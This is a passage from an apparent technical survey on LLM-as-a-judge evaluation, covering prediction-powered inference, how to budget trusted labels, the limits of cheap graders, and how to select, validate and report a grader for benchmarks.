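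Training gives extra weight to items the router's choices get wrong in the accuracy calculation, and to expensive items in the cost calculation. It also penalizes spending and adjusts the penalty to keep the cost within the budget.

The researchers tested RACER on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on, with a budget four times the cost of grading without reasoning. The table compares RACER with the most accurate of three earlier routers.

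| Grader | RACER: accuracy | RACER: cost | Best earlier router: accuracy | Best earlier router: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.2% | 3.6 | 71.6% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.8% | 3.4 | 84.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.0% | 3.9 | 88.9% | 3.4 |

RACER gained 0.64, 1.10 and 1.06 points at the three sizes, but at two of them it used more of the budget than its closest rival, which may explain part of the gain. On new items from the same source as its training data, it was at least as accurate as using reasoning for every item, at about half the cost. It can exceed that accuracy because reasoning sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

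In a separate test of the protection against changed data, Zhang and colleagues trained one set of routers on items where reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as not reasoning, then tested them on items where it cost 4.7 times as much. A version that guarded only against higher costs stayed within the budget but was less accurate than the simple router. In the opposite case, where reasoning became cheaper, all the routers stayed within the budget and the version that guarded only accuracy did best. Guarding against very large changes makes the router leave reasoning off where it would have helped.

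Training such a router takes far more data than setting a threshold. For the main tests, the researchers used 40,000 labeled comparisons and graded each one in both modes. Few benchmarks are large enough to justify that expense, but using an existing router that works on similar items would avoid it.

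## Dividing a budget between cheap grades and trusted labels

Escalation is meant to get each verdict right, but most benchmarks report only an average, which is easier to get right. A cheap grader can grade every answer, and a small random sample of trusted labels can measure how far off its average is. The labels can come from people or a stronger model. If they come from a model, the result estimates the score that model would have given, including any bias it has.

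The methods below keep the trusted labels in the final estimate and calculate how many to buy. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), evaluators commonly check the grader's agreement with experts on a convenience sample instead and, if agreement is high enough, use the grader alone from then on.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, takes the grader's average and adds the average error found on the labeled items. Let G be the cheap grade of an item and H its trusted label, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If N items have only a cheap grade and n randomly chosen items have both, the estimate is

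score = (average of G over the N items) + (average of H − G over the n items)

Suppose a grader passes 64% of 1,000 answers. On 100 other answers from the same model, the grader passes 12 that experts fail and fails 4 that experts pass. The correction is (4 − 12)/100, or −8 points, so the estimated score is 56%. The standard error of this estimate is about 4.2 points, compared with 5.0 points using the 100 expert labels alone.

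The PPI estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, as long as the labeled answers are a random sample. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, it doesn't divide by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so a weak grader increases the uncertainty less. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect.

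A poor grader can still make PPI less precise than the labels alone. A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this in large samples by giving the grades a weight λ:

score = (average of H over the n items) + λ × (average of G over the N items − average of G over the n items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. In the example, the best value is 0.64, which lowers the standard error to 3.8 points. Chen and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, the tuned version has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can reach in large samples.

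### The best share of items to label

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many items should get a trusted label when both kinds of grade cost money. Every item gets a cheap grade at price c_g, and each has a probability π of also going to the expensive rater at price c_h. The correction H − G for each of these items counts 1/π times, to stand in for the items that didn't go. For T items,

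cost = T × (c_g + π × c_h)

variance = (V − M + M/π) / T

V is the variance of the trusted labels, which is θ(1 − θ) for a true pass rate θ. M is the average squared difference between H and G. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the share of items on which the two disagree.

Multiplying cost by variance cancels T and gives the money needed for a given precision. Only two terms of the product depend on π. One is π × c_h × (V − M), which grows with π, and the other is c_g × M/π, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

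π = √[(c_g / c_h) × M / (V − M)]

The best share therefore rises with the grader's error rate and with its price. If the formula gives more than 1, the grader isn't worth using, and every item should go to the expensive rater. When the true rate is 50% and a cheap grade costs 1% as much as an expensive one, this happens if the two raters agree on less than about 75% of the items.

### What seven points of accuracy are worth

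Suppose the true rate is 50%, a trusted label costs $5, a cheap grade costs 5 cents, and the goal is a standard error of 2 points. If the grader agrees with the trusted labels on 90% of items, V is 0.25 and M is 0.10, so π = √(0.01 × 0.10/0.15) = 0.082. The table compares this grader with one that costs the same and agrees on 97% of items.

| | Labels only | 90% agreement | 97% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
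| Share sent to the expensive rater | 100% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Items needed | 625 | 3,437 | 2,581 |
| Trusted labels | 625 | 281 | 95 |
| Total cost | $3,125 | $1,575 | $606 |
| Relative cost | 100% | 50% | 19% |

The extra seven points of agreement are worth about $970 here, nearly a third of the cost of using labels alone. The better grader could cost 15 times as much (75 cents per grade) before it lost its advantage. A lower price helps much less. Even if the 90% grader were free, the total would fall only to 40% of the cost of labels alone, because most of the money goes to the labels that correct its errors.

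These figures leave out the cost of producing the answers, and this method needs far more answers. The section on costs estimates 8 cents per answer for Claude Fable 5.2, and at that price the 90% grader still saves more than 40%. But an attempt by Claude Opus 5 at an OSWorld-Pro task costs $3.36. At that price, the best plan sends two-thirds of the items to the expensive rater and saves about 3%.

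### Labeling hard items more often

If the grader makes most of its mistakes on recognizable kinds of items, trusted labels are more useful on those items. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the probability of sending an item x to the expensive rater should be proportional to the square root of u(x), the grader's expected squared error on items like x, until u(x) reaches a threshold above which every item goes to the expensive rater. The best threshold has no simple formula, so they find it by trying a range of values.

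Suppose the 90% grader is right on 98% of the easy items, which make up 80% of the test, and on 58% of the hard ones. Its error rate is 21 times as high on the hard items, but the best sampling rate for them is only about 4.6 (√21) times as high. Under the rule, 3.7% of the easy items and 16.7% of the hard ones go to the expensive rater. For the same precision, the cost falls from 50% to 32% of what using labels alone would cost.

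Here, every item has some chance of getting a trusted label, so the sample also measures how often the cheap grader is confidently wrong. Escalation would miss these errors because it never checks items on which the grader is confident. The weights account for the unequal chances, so an easy item with a 3.7% chance counts 27 times and a hard one with a 16.7% chance counts 6 times.

With weights that large, an overconfident grader makes the estimate less precise, though still unbiased. If the grader assigns near-certainty to items it often gets wrong, few of those items are labeled, and each error found among them shifts the estimate a lot.

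### Results on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' replies. For the expensive rating, they used the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, five for each order of the replies, rather than a person's judgment. The cheap grader was the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on other pairs of chatbots.

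They took the settings for the sampling rule from those other pairs. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the version that favors hard items needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. It needed about 50% when they kept only the quarter of comparisons on which Gemma was most certain and the quarter on which Gemma was least certain. On this subset, favoring hard items was clearly better than sampling all items at the same rate. On the full set it was only slightly better, because Gemma's stated uncertainty varied little.

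Favoring hard items also added little to a fixed sampling rate on a dataset in which people had judged whether answers were correct and supported by a cited document. A version given the grader's actual errors did much better on several datasets, so better estimates of uncertainty could save more money.

The rule depends on V, M and u(x), which are unknown at the start. Without a similar dataset to borrow these settings from, one has to label some items first. Angelopoulos and colleagues labeled the first 200 items, estimated the settings from them and then switched to the rule, keeping the 200 labels in the final estimate. The improvement was smaller than with borrowed settings.

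For a rough result, 200 labels are more than enough, since reaching a typical error of 5 points takes at most 100 labels without any grader. In the example with a 2-point target, starting with 200 labels raises the cost from 50% to about 66% of the labels-only cost.

Reusing the settings from an earlier model is less risky than reusing its error rates for a Rogan–Gladen correction. Wrong settings waste money by sending too many or too few items to the expensive rater, but they don't bias the score, because the correction still uses labels on the new model's own answers.

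### When the grader is no better than the evaluated model

Better sampling and tuning can't remove the need for many trusted labels if the grades carry too little information. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that an unlimited supply of pass-or-fail grades can reduce the number of trusted labels by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grades and the labels. Equivalently, ρ² is the largest share of the labels that the grades can replace. Tuned PPI reaches this limit, and no other unbiased method can beat it without using more information about the individual items.

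They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader's agreement with the trusted labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In that case, using the grades can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

A count of errors shows why. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the grader misjudges 100 of the answers. If the grader passes 20 of the model's 100 wrong answers, it catches the other 80. Its remaining 80 errors are correct answers that it failed, so half of its 160 "fail" verdicts are mistaken. The share is still half if the grader passes any other number of wrong answers below 100, and it is higher if the grader makes more errors than the model.

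In the best case, the grader catches all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 correct ones. Each of the 200 failed answers is equally likely to be right or wrong, and only trusted labels can show how many are right. The grades reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% instead, the factor is 1.6.

The table applies the formula to graders with equal sensitivity and specificity.

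| Sensitivity and specificity | Score of 50% | Score of 90% | Score of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 97% | 8.6 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 25 | 9.7 | 2.9 |

The same grader becomes less useful as the models it grades improve. The last column also applies to a safety test on which 2% of responses are harmful. On such a test, even a grader that is 99% accurate reduces the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of only about three.

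Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation between grades and trusted labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as graders. The graders had no answer key, so an answer passed if it matched the grader's own. The largest possible reduction in the number of trusted labels needed was below a factor of two for every evaluated model except Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than the graders. The factor was often well below two, even when GPT-4 graded a somewhat weaker model. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader and expert preferences as the trusted labels, it was below two for all six models.

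Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but not enough to change the conclusion. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 points less accurate than the grader. Dividing the questions into groups and correcting each group separately also rarely gained more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

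The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. The limit depends on whether judging an answer is easier than producing it. If a grader makes a quarter as many mistakes as the evaluated model, it rises from two to eight.

Reference answers can raise the limit further on some tasks. The formula above gives a limit of about a 20-fold reduction in labels for Luong and colleagues' grader of short mathematical answers, but only about a twofold reduction for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which used reference solutions to grade proofs in Grayzel's study.

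For the newest models on open-ended tasks without references, evaluators can therefore expect to need at least half as many expert labels as they would without a grader. This holds whether the grader is a cheap model that is less accurate than the model it grades or a flagship of about the same ability.

### Graders that add almost nothing

Even expensive graders are still weak at some tasks, such as predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of comparisons. If preferences are evenly split, ordinary PPI would be less precise at that level of agreement than the human labels alone. If the errors are also equally common in both directions, even the tuned version could replace at most 13% of the labels.

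Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders on preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used a random 10% of the human verdicts, 41 to 49 per pair of models, as labels. The 90% confidence intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Even the tuned PPI intervals were wider than the roughly 24 to 26 points that the usual formula gives for the labels alone, so the graders seem to have contributed little or nothing.

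Estimating λ from so few labels adds noise. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), tuned PPI beats the labels alone on normally distributed data only if the correlation between grades and labels is at least 1/√(n − 2). With 49 labels, that threshold is about 0.15. On one pair, Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B, the correlation was about 0.14 for each grader. The exact threshold is different for pass-or-fail data, but this suggests that grades so weakly correlated with the labels aren't worth using when there are so few labels.

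Depending on the correction used, adding a model grader can also increase the number of human labels needed. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions without the answer key. They compared the number of human labels needed for a Rogan–Gladen correction with the number needed to estimate the score from labels alone. The grader reduced the number of labels needed in only six of the 56 pairings of grader and graded model, and in none of the pairings on a similar test with images.

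A grader's agreement with the trusted labels was a poor guide to how many labels it saved. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as using no grader. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correctly and saved about 30% of the labels. After counting the price of the grades, the six pairings that saved labels saved money only if a human label cost more than 9 cents to $21.55, depending on the pairing. Tuned PPI would avoid most of the losses, because in large samples it never needs more labels than using no grader. It is still subject to Dorner's limit.

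Choi and colleagues also tested a way to save labels without a grader. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence, then labeled a random sample from each group in proportion to the group's size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. That is roughly the benefit of 25% more labels, and the method works even if the stated confidence is too high. Labeling the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many labels went to the smallest groups and too few to the largest.

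### More items, more labels or a better grader

The variance of the PPI estimate can be split into two parts:

V/T + M × (1/π − 1)/T

The first part comes from having a limited number of test items, and the second from labeling only some of them. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, a true rate of 50%, a grader that is right 90% of the time and 82 trusted labels. The first part would give a standard error of 1.6 points on its own, and the second would give 3.3. The table shows three ways to improve the result at the prices used earlier.

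| Change | Added cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 more items | $50, plus the answers | 3.6 points |
| 82 more trusted labels | $410 | 2.8 points |
| A 97% grader at ten times the price | $450 | 2.4 points |

Doubling the number of items barely helps because the labels are the limiting factor. The better grader helps slightly more than the extra labels at a similar price. With a 99% grader, the second part would fall to 1.1 points, and more items would then be the better purchase. If the aim is only to know the model's score on these 1,000 items, the first part disappears, and only more labels or a better grader can help.

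Paying more doesn't guarantee a better grader. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a budget among several graders, tested with 250 labeled items. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts correlated with human preferences no better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash's did, so using Pro alone was never the best choice. Flash alone was the best simple option on small budgets, and the two together were best on large ones. The method did at least as well as these options by adjusting the mix of graders to the budget.

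They also varied how long Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about mathematical solutions, from 125 to 500 words. The shortest reasoning was the best value on a small budget, and longer reasoning became worthwhile as the budget grew. Longer reasoning made the verdicts correlate better with the labels but didn't generally reduce their average bias. The remaining bias matters little with PPI, which removes it, but it would distort a score based on the grader alone.

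Label costs grow with the number of models on a leaderboard because the grader's bias can differ for each model, so each needs its own trusted labels. In the example with a 90% grader and a 2-point standard error, grading 20 models would take about 5,600 trusted labels and cost $31,500. Spending more of the label budget on models whose order is still unclear can save money, but ordinary PPI assumes that earlier results don't influence which items get labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier results do influence that choice.

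## Testing candidate graders before choosing one

A grader that does well on one task often does badly on another, so published results can suggest candidates but can't show which one to choose. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five graders choose the better reply in 4,000 chatbot comparisons that people had already voted on, and used each grader's choices to rank nine chatbots. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna are all low-priced models, so price would not have predicted this order.

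Choosing a grader for a particular benchmark takes five steps:

1. State the decision that the score will inform and which kind of grading error would do more harm.
2. Collect a sample of the evaluated models' real outputs and get trusted labels for it.
3. Run graders from several price tiers on the sample.
4. Discard any grader that costs more than another and is also less accurate.
5. Take the cheapest remaining grader that meets a standard set in advance.

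### The decision and the standard

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends deciding what the scores will be used to judge, such as single responses or whole systems, before choosing a grader. Ranking models requires a grader that is equally strict with all of them, while applying a score limit for release requires one that makes few errors near that limit.

The direction of the errors can decide between two similar graders. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, compared DeepSeek and Claude as graders. DeepSeek tended to be stricter than a human grader, and Claude more lenient. The researchers chose DeepSeek partly because its errors would make the compressed models' recovery look too small rather than too large.

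A grader can meet a lower standard if the final score will combine its grades with trusted labels, as in prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a grader is worth using this way if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Without trusted labels to correct the grader's scores, even high agreement doesn't justify running significance tests on them. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect", presumably because little random noise remained to hide a small bias.

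### Collecting the labeled sample

The evaluated models need to answer only once. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, Inspect can store outputs without grading them and run any number of graders on them later.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, its US counterpart and other evaluators, recommends sampling passes, failures, borderline cases and every grade in the rubric. If a grader only flags problems, people should also label outputs it didn't flag, or its misses will go unnoticed. Ideally, labelers don't see the grader's verdicts or know what result the researchers expect. Oversampling rare cases is useful, but the error rates then need to be weighted by each group's true share.

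Candidate graders need to be tested on each criterion separately. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), F1 ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 at detecting guesses to 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at detecting tool failures.

Comparing a grader with another model can't replace comparing it with human votes. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots where the human votes had a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22 pairs, but both got the same pair wrong, so checking one against the other didn't catch the mistake. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. Requiring Haiku to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left conclusions for only eight pairs. Without the human votes, nobody could have told which of the two was the poor grader.

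### How many items to label

Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation sample as an open question. In their example, they labeled a quarter of the data. The size can be calculated once the aim is clear.

Suppose two graders judge the same n items. Let ψ be the share of items on which exactly one of them is right, and d the difference in their accuracy. The standard error of the measured difference is √[(ψ − d²)/n]. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, d must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

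n = 2.80² × (ψ − d²) / d²

If ψ is 10% and d is 2 points, n = 7.84 × 0.0996/0.0004, or about 2,000 items.

Showing that a cheap grader is less than some margin M worse than an expensive one takes far fewer. This non-inferiority test is one-sided, so 1.645 replaces 1.96. If the two are in fact equally accurate,

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × ψ / M²

A margin of 5 points requires 6.18 × 0.10/0.0025, or about 250 items. If the cheap grader is really 2 points worse, only 3 points of the margin are left and the test requires about 680 items.

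| Items on which exactly one grader is right | To detect a 2-point difference | To show "less than 5 points worse", if equal | The same, if 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 120 | 340 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 250 | 680 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 490 | 1,370 |

Grayzel's reported intervals for GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.7 imply that exactly one of the two models was right on about 12% of the proofs. At that rate, two equally accurate graders would have passed his 5-point test on 200 proofs only about two-thirds of the time. The formulas assume independent items, so a sample with many answers to the same few questions has to be larger.

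A 5-point margin in overall accuracy is too loose for many safety tests. If harm is rare and all the extra errors are false alarms, the reported harm rate rises by almost 5 points. The comparison between graders should then use only harmless responses and a smaller margin. A 1-point margin requires about 1,240 harmless responses if exactly one of the two graders is right on 2% of them.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, most of these items don't need labels. Running two graders on unlabeled outputs measures ψ. When they disagree, exactly one is right, so labeling only the disagreements shows which is more accurate. *Damage Predicts Recovery* ran DeepSeek and Claude on 3,000 responses and labeled all 252 disagreements, plus 252 agreements to estimate how often both were wrong. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the human labeler on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. That gap is about 2.6 standard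 errors, but it would have been about one with 504 labels on a random sample.

### Running the candidates

Small tests can eliminate most candidates before the full test. Biskupski and Kleber began with 37 models and 15 inoffensive examples, and dropped the seven models that returned the requested format less than 90% of the time. They then tried the remaining 30 on about 30 items from each dataset. Small models needed an F1 of 0.85 to continue, while larger ones needed 0.90 because they cost more. After excluding models for low accuracy, content filtering or slow responses, they ran the remaining 12 five times on the full data. The results would be easier to interpret if every model had to meet the same standard and price were considered afterwards.

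Two benchmarks chose a grader that scored slightly below the best candidate. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, compared graders with two experts. The average kappa was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. *PRBench* chose o4-mini over GPT-4.1 because it was cheaper. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language teaching, chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, although its F1 was 0.6 points below the best, because it gave the same verdicts on every rerun and cost about $0.003 per task.

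Sometimes no cheap candidate passes. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) needed a grader to detect when a model's reasoning doesn't match its answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to return valid output, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the subtler mismatches. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, though it identified none of the five examples in which the reasoning contradicted itself.

When a team tests many graders or prompts on one sample, the winner's score is partly due to luck. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* therefore recommends retesting the chosen setup on data that wasn't used to choose it.

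### A worked choice

Suppose a team has a safety benchmark of 1,000 prompts and five models to evaluate. Grading a response takes 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The team tests four graders, one from each price tier, on 500 responses that experts label for $5 each. The labels cost $2,500, and running all four graders costs $28 at the list prices in the section on costs. The error rates in this example are invented.

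| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.90 | 0.97 | $0.40 |
| Middle | 0.92 | 0.99 | $8 |
| Upper middle | 0.90 | 0.98 | $16 |
| Flagship | 0.97 | 0.995 | $32 |

The team discards the upper-middle grader, which costs twice as much as the middle one and did worse on both measures. The 500 labels are too few to prove that it is worse, but the team has no reason to pay more without evidence that it is better.

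The remaining graders would report these harm rates on average:

| Model | True harm rate | Small | Middle | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| B | 2% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| C | 4% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| D | 8% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| E | 20% | 20.4% | 19.2% | 19.8% |

During development, the team expects to grade 200 versions of model D while trying to make it safer. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 8% to 4%. If each version's responses are treated as a separate sample, this takes about 970 responses per version with the small grader, 710 with the middle one and 620 with the flagship. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, which is enough for any of the three, so the team chooses the small grader. Grading all 200 versions with it costs $80, compared with $1,600 for the middle grader and $6,400 for the flagship.

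The company will release a model only if its reported harm rate is at most 3%. Releasing a harmful model is the worse error, so the team requires at most a 10% chance of releasing a model with a true rate of 4%, such as model C, and at most a 20% chance of blocking one with a true rate of 2%, such as model B. With any of the three graders, the company would release model C no more than about 2% of the time. It would block model B almost always with the small grader, about a third of the time with the middle one and about a tenth of the time with the flagship. Only the flagship meets both requirements, and $32 per model is a small price for a release decision.

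The team could instead raise the limit to allow for each grader's errors. With the small grader, the limit would be 5.6%, but the team would still release model C about 14% of the time. The middle grader would just meet the standard with a limit of 3.7%. However, if its specificity on model C were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the team would release the model about a quarter of the time. Saving $24 per model isn't worth that risk. The flagship with the original limit is safer, because false alarms can only make a model look worse. Even if it raised no false alarms, the team would release model C less than 10% of the time.

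### Keeping the grader fixed

In this example, model B's harm rate is 4.7% with the small grader and 2.4% with the flagship. If the team switched from the small grader to the flagship between runs, the rate would seem to halve even though the model hadn't changed. Santano used one grader throughout so that every measurement was on the same scale.

A new version of the same grader can cause a similar jump. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays and compared five older models with their successors. All five changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Choosing a specific version helps, but some vendors' model names are aliases that can later point to a different model.

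Different companies may host the same open-weight model with different software or numerical precision. Grayzel used a service that sends each request to one of several hosts. Agreement with the human graders varied most between runs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (a standard deviation of 2.4 points), which was served by ten hosts. It varied least for Gemma-4-31B (1.1 points), where a single host handled about 93% of requests. With only three models, this pattern could be a coincidence, but Grayzel recommends choosing one host and recording which host served each request.

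Settings can also change without anyone noticing. Santano found that GPT-5.4 doesn't reason by default, while the other models tested use high effort. Inspect's fallback is to let a model grade itself, so a comparison of five models could use five different graders. AISI documents an option that stops the run with an error instead.

A grader's verdict can vary between runs even when nothing else changes. Han and Kim had models grade 500 comparisons three times each. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on 100% of them, Haiku on 94% and Luna on 81%. Inspect puts a new random code in its default prompts for each request, to defend against answers that imitate the prompt's markers, so regrading an answer doesn't send exactly the same text.

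Periodically regrading a fixed set of outputs can detect a change in the grader. This requires no trusted labels, because it compares the grader only with its own earlier verdicts. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest shift needed about 100. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information, and by the formula above, detecting a 5-point shift in the pass rate takes about 300 outputs if 10% of the verdicts change.

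### Replacing a retired grader

Vendors eventually withdraw old models, sometimes with little warning. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones.

If there is time, it is best to regrade every model's stored outputs with both the old and the new grader. Regrading with the old grader shows how much of the difference between the two graders' scores is ordinary variation between runs. If the old grader is no longer available, its stored verdicts can still be compared with the new grader's verdicts on the same outputs. By default, Inspect adds new scores to a log next to the old ones.

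The new grader also needs its own test, because a prompt or rubric that works for one model may not work for another. Dubois and colleagues recommend validating the whole setup again. The old trusted labels are still usable because they don't depend on the grader. However, newer models may make mistakes that the old sample doesn't contain.

The leaderboard should then show scores from the new grader for every model. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark on German law, regraded every output when it replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini, and its conclusions about tiers of models didn't change. Regrading is usually affordable, since the evaluated models don't have to answer again. With the middle grader above, regrading 50 models would cost $400.

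If some outputs are lost, the old scores need an adjustment before they can be compared with new ones. Sunkavalli used essays with human scores to put two versions of a grader on the same scale, which reduced a false drop of 133 points to almost zero, though the two versions still disagreed about individual essays. For pass-or-fail verdicts, subtracting a constant isn't enough, because the shift depends on the tested model's true pass rate (see the section on grading errors).

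### What to report

Dev and colleagues note that researchers rarely test the grader's model, rubric and prompt systematically or report on them with benchmark results. A useful report would state:

- the grader's exact version, the company hosting it and the dates of grading;
- the full prompt, including any rubric or reference answers, and the reasoning effort, temperature and number of calls per item;
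- the range of possible scores and the rule for extracting a score from the reply, which *JudgeMoE* (2026) counts as part of the measurement;
- the number of input and output tokens, the total cost and the date of the prices;
- sensitivity and specificity, for each evaluated model if possible, with the number of labels and who made them;
- how much the verdicts change on repeated runs and with a reworded prompt, and the results of any tests with edited responses;
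- the number of refusals and unreadable verdicts for each evaluated model, and how they affect the score;
- which other graders were tested, and whether the final check used new labels.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains why the error rates and the reworded prompts matter. Reliability statistics calculated without trusted labels depend partly on the answers being graded, so they don't show how good the grader is.

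A grader's refusals and unreadable verdicts are easy to undercount. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect records grader failures separately from refusals by the evaluated model and reports how many items have no score. But if the model answers a question twice and the grader fails on one answer, Inspect by default uses only the other answer's score and counts the item as scored. The individual records still show the failure, so the report should count failures from those.

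In Han and Kim's study, Opus 5.5 refused 76 of 10,000 requests, Sonnet 5.5 refused 39 and the three low-priced graders refused none. Those were ordinary chatbot conversations, and refusals could be much more common on a safety benchmark.
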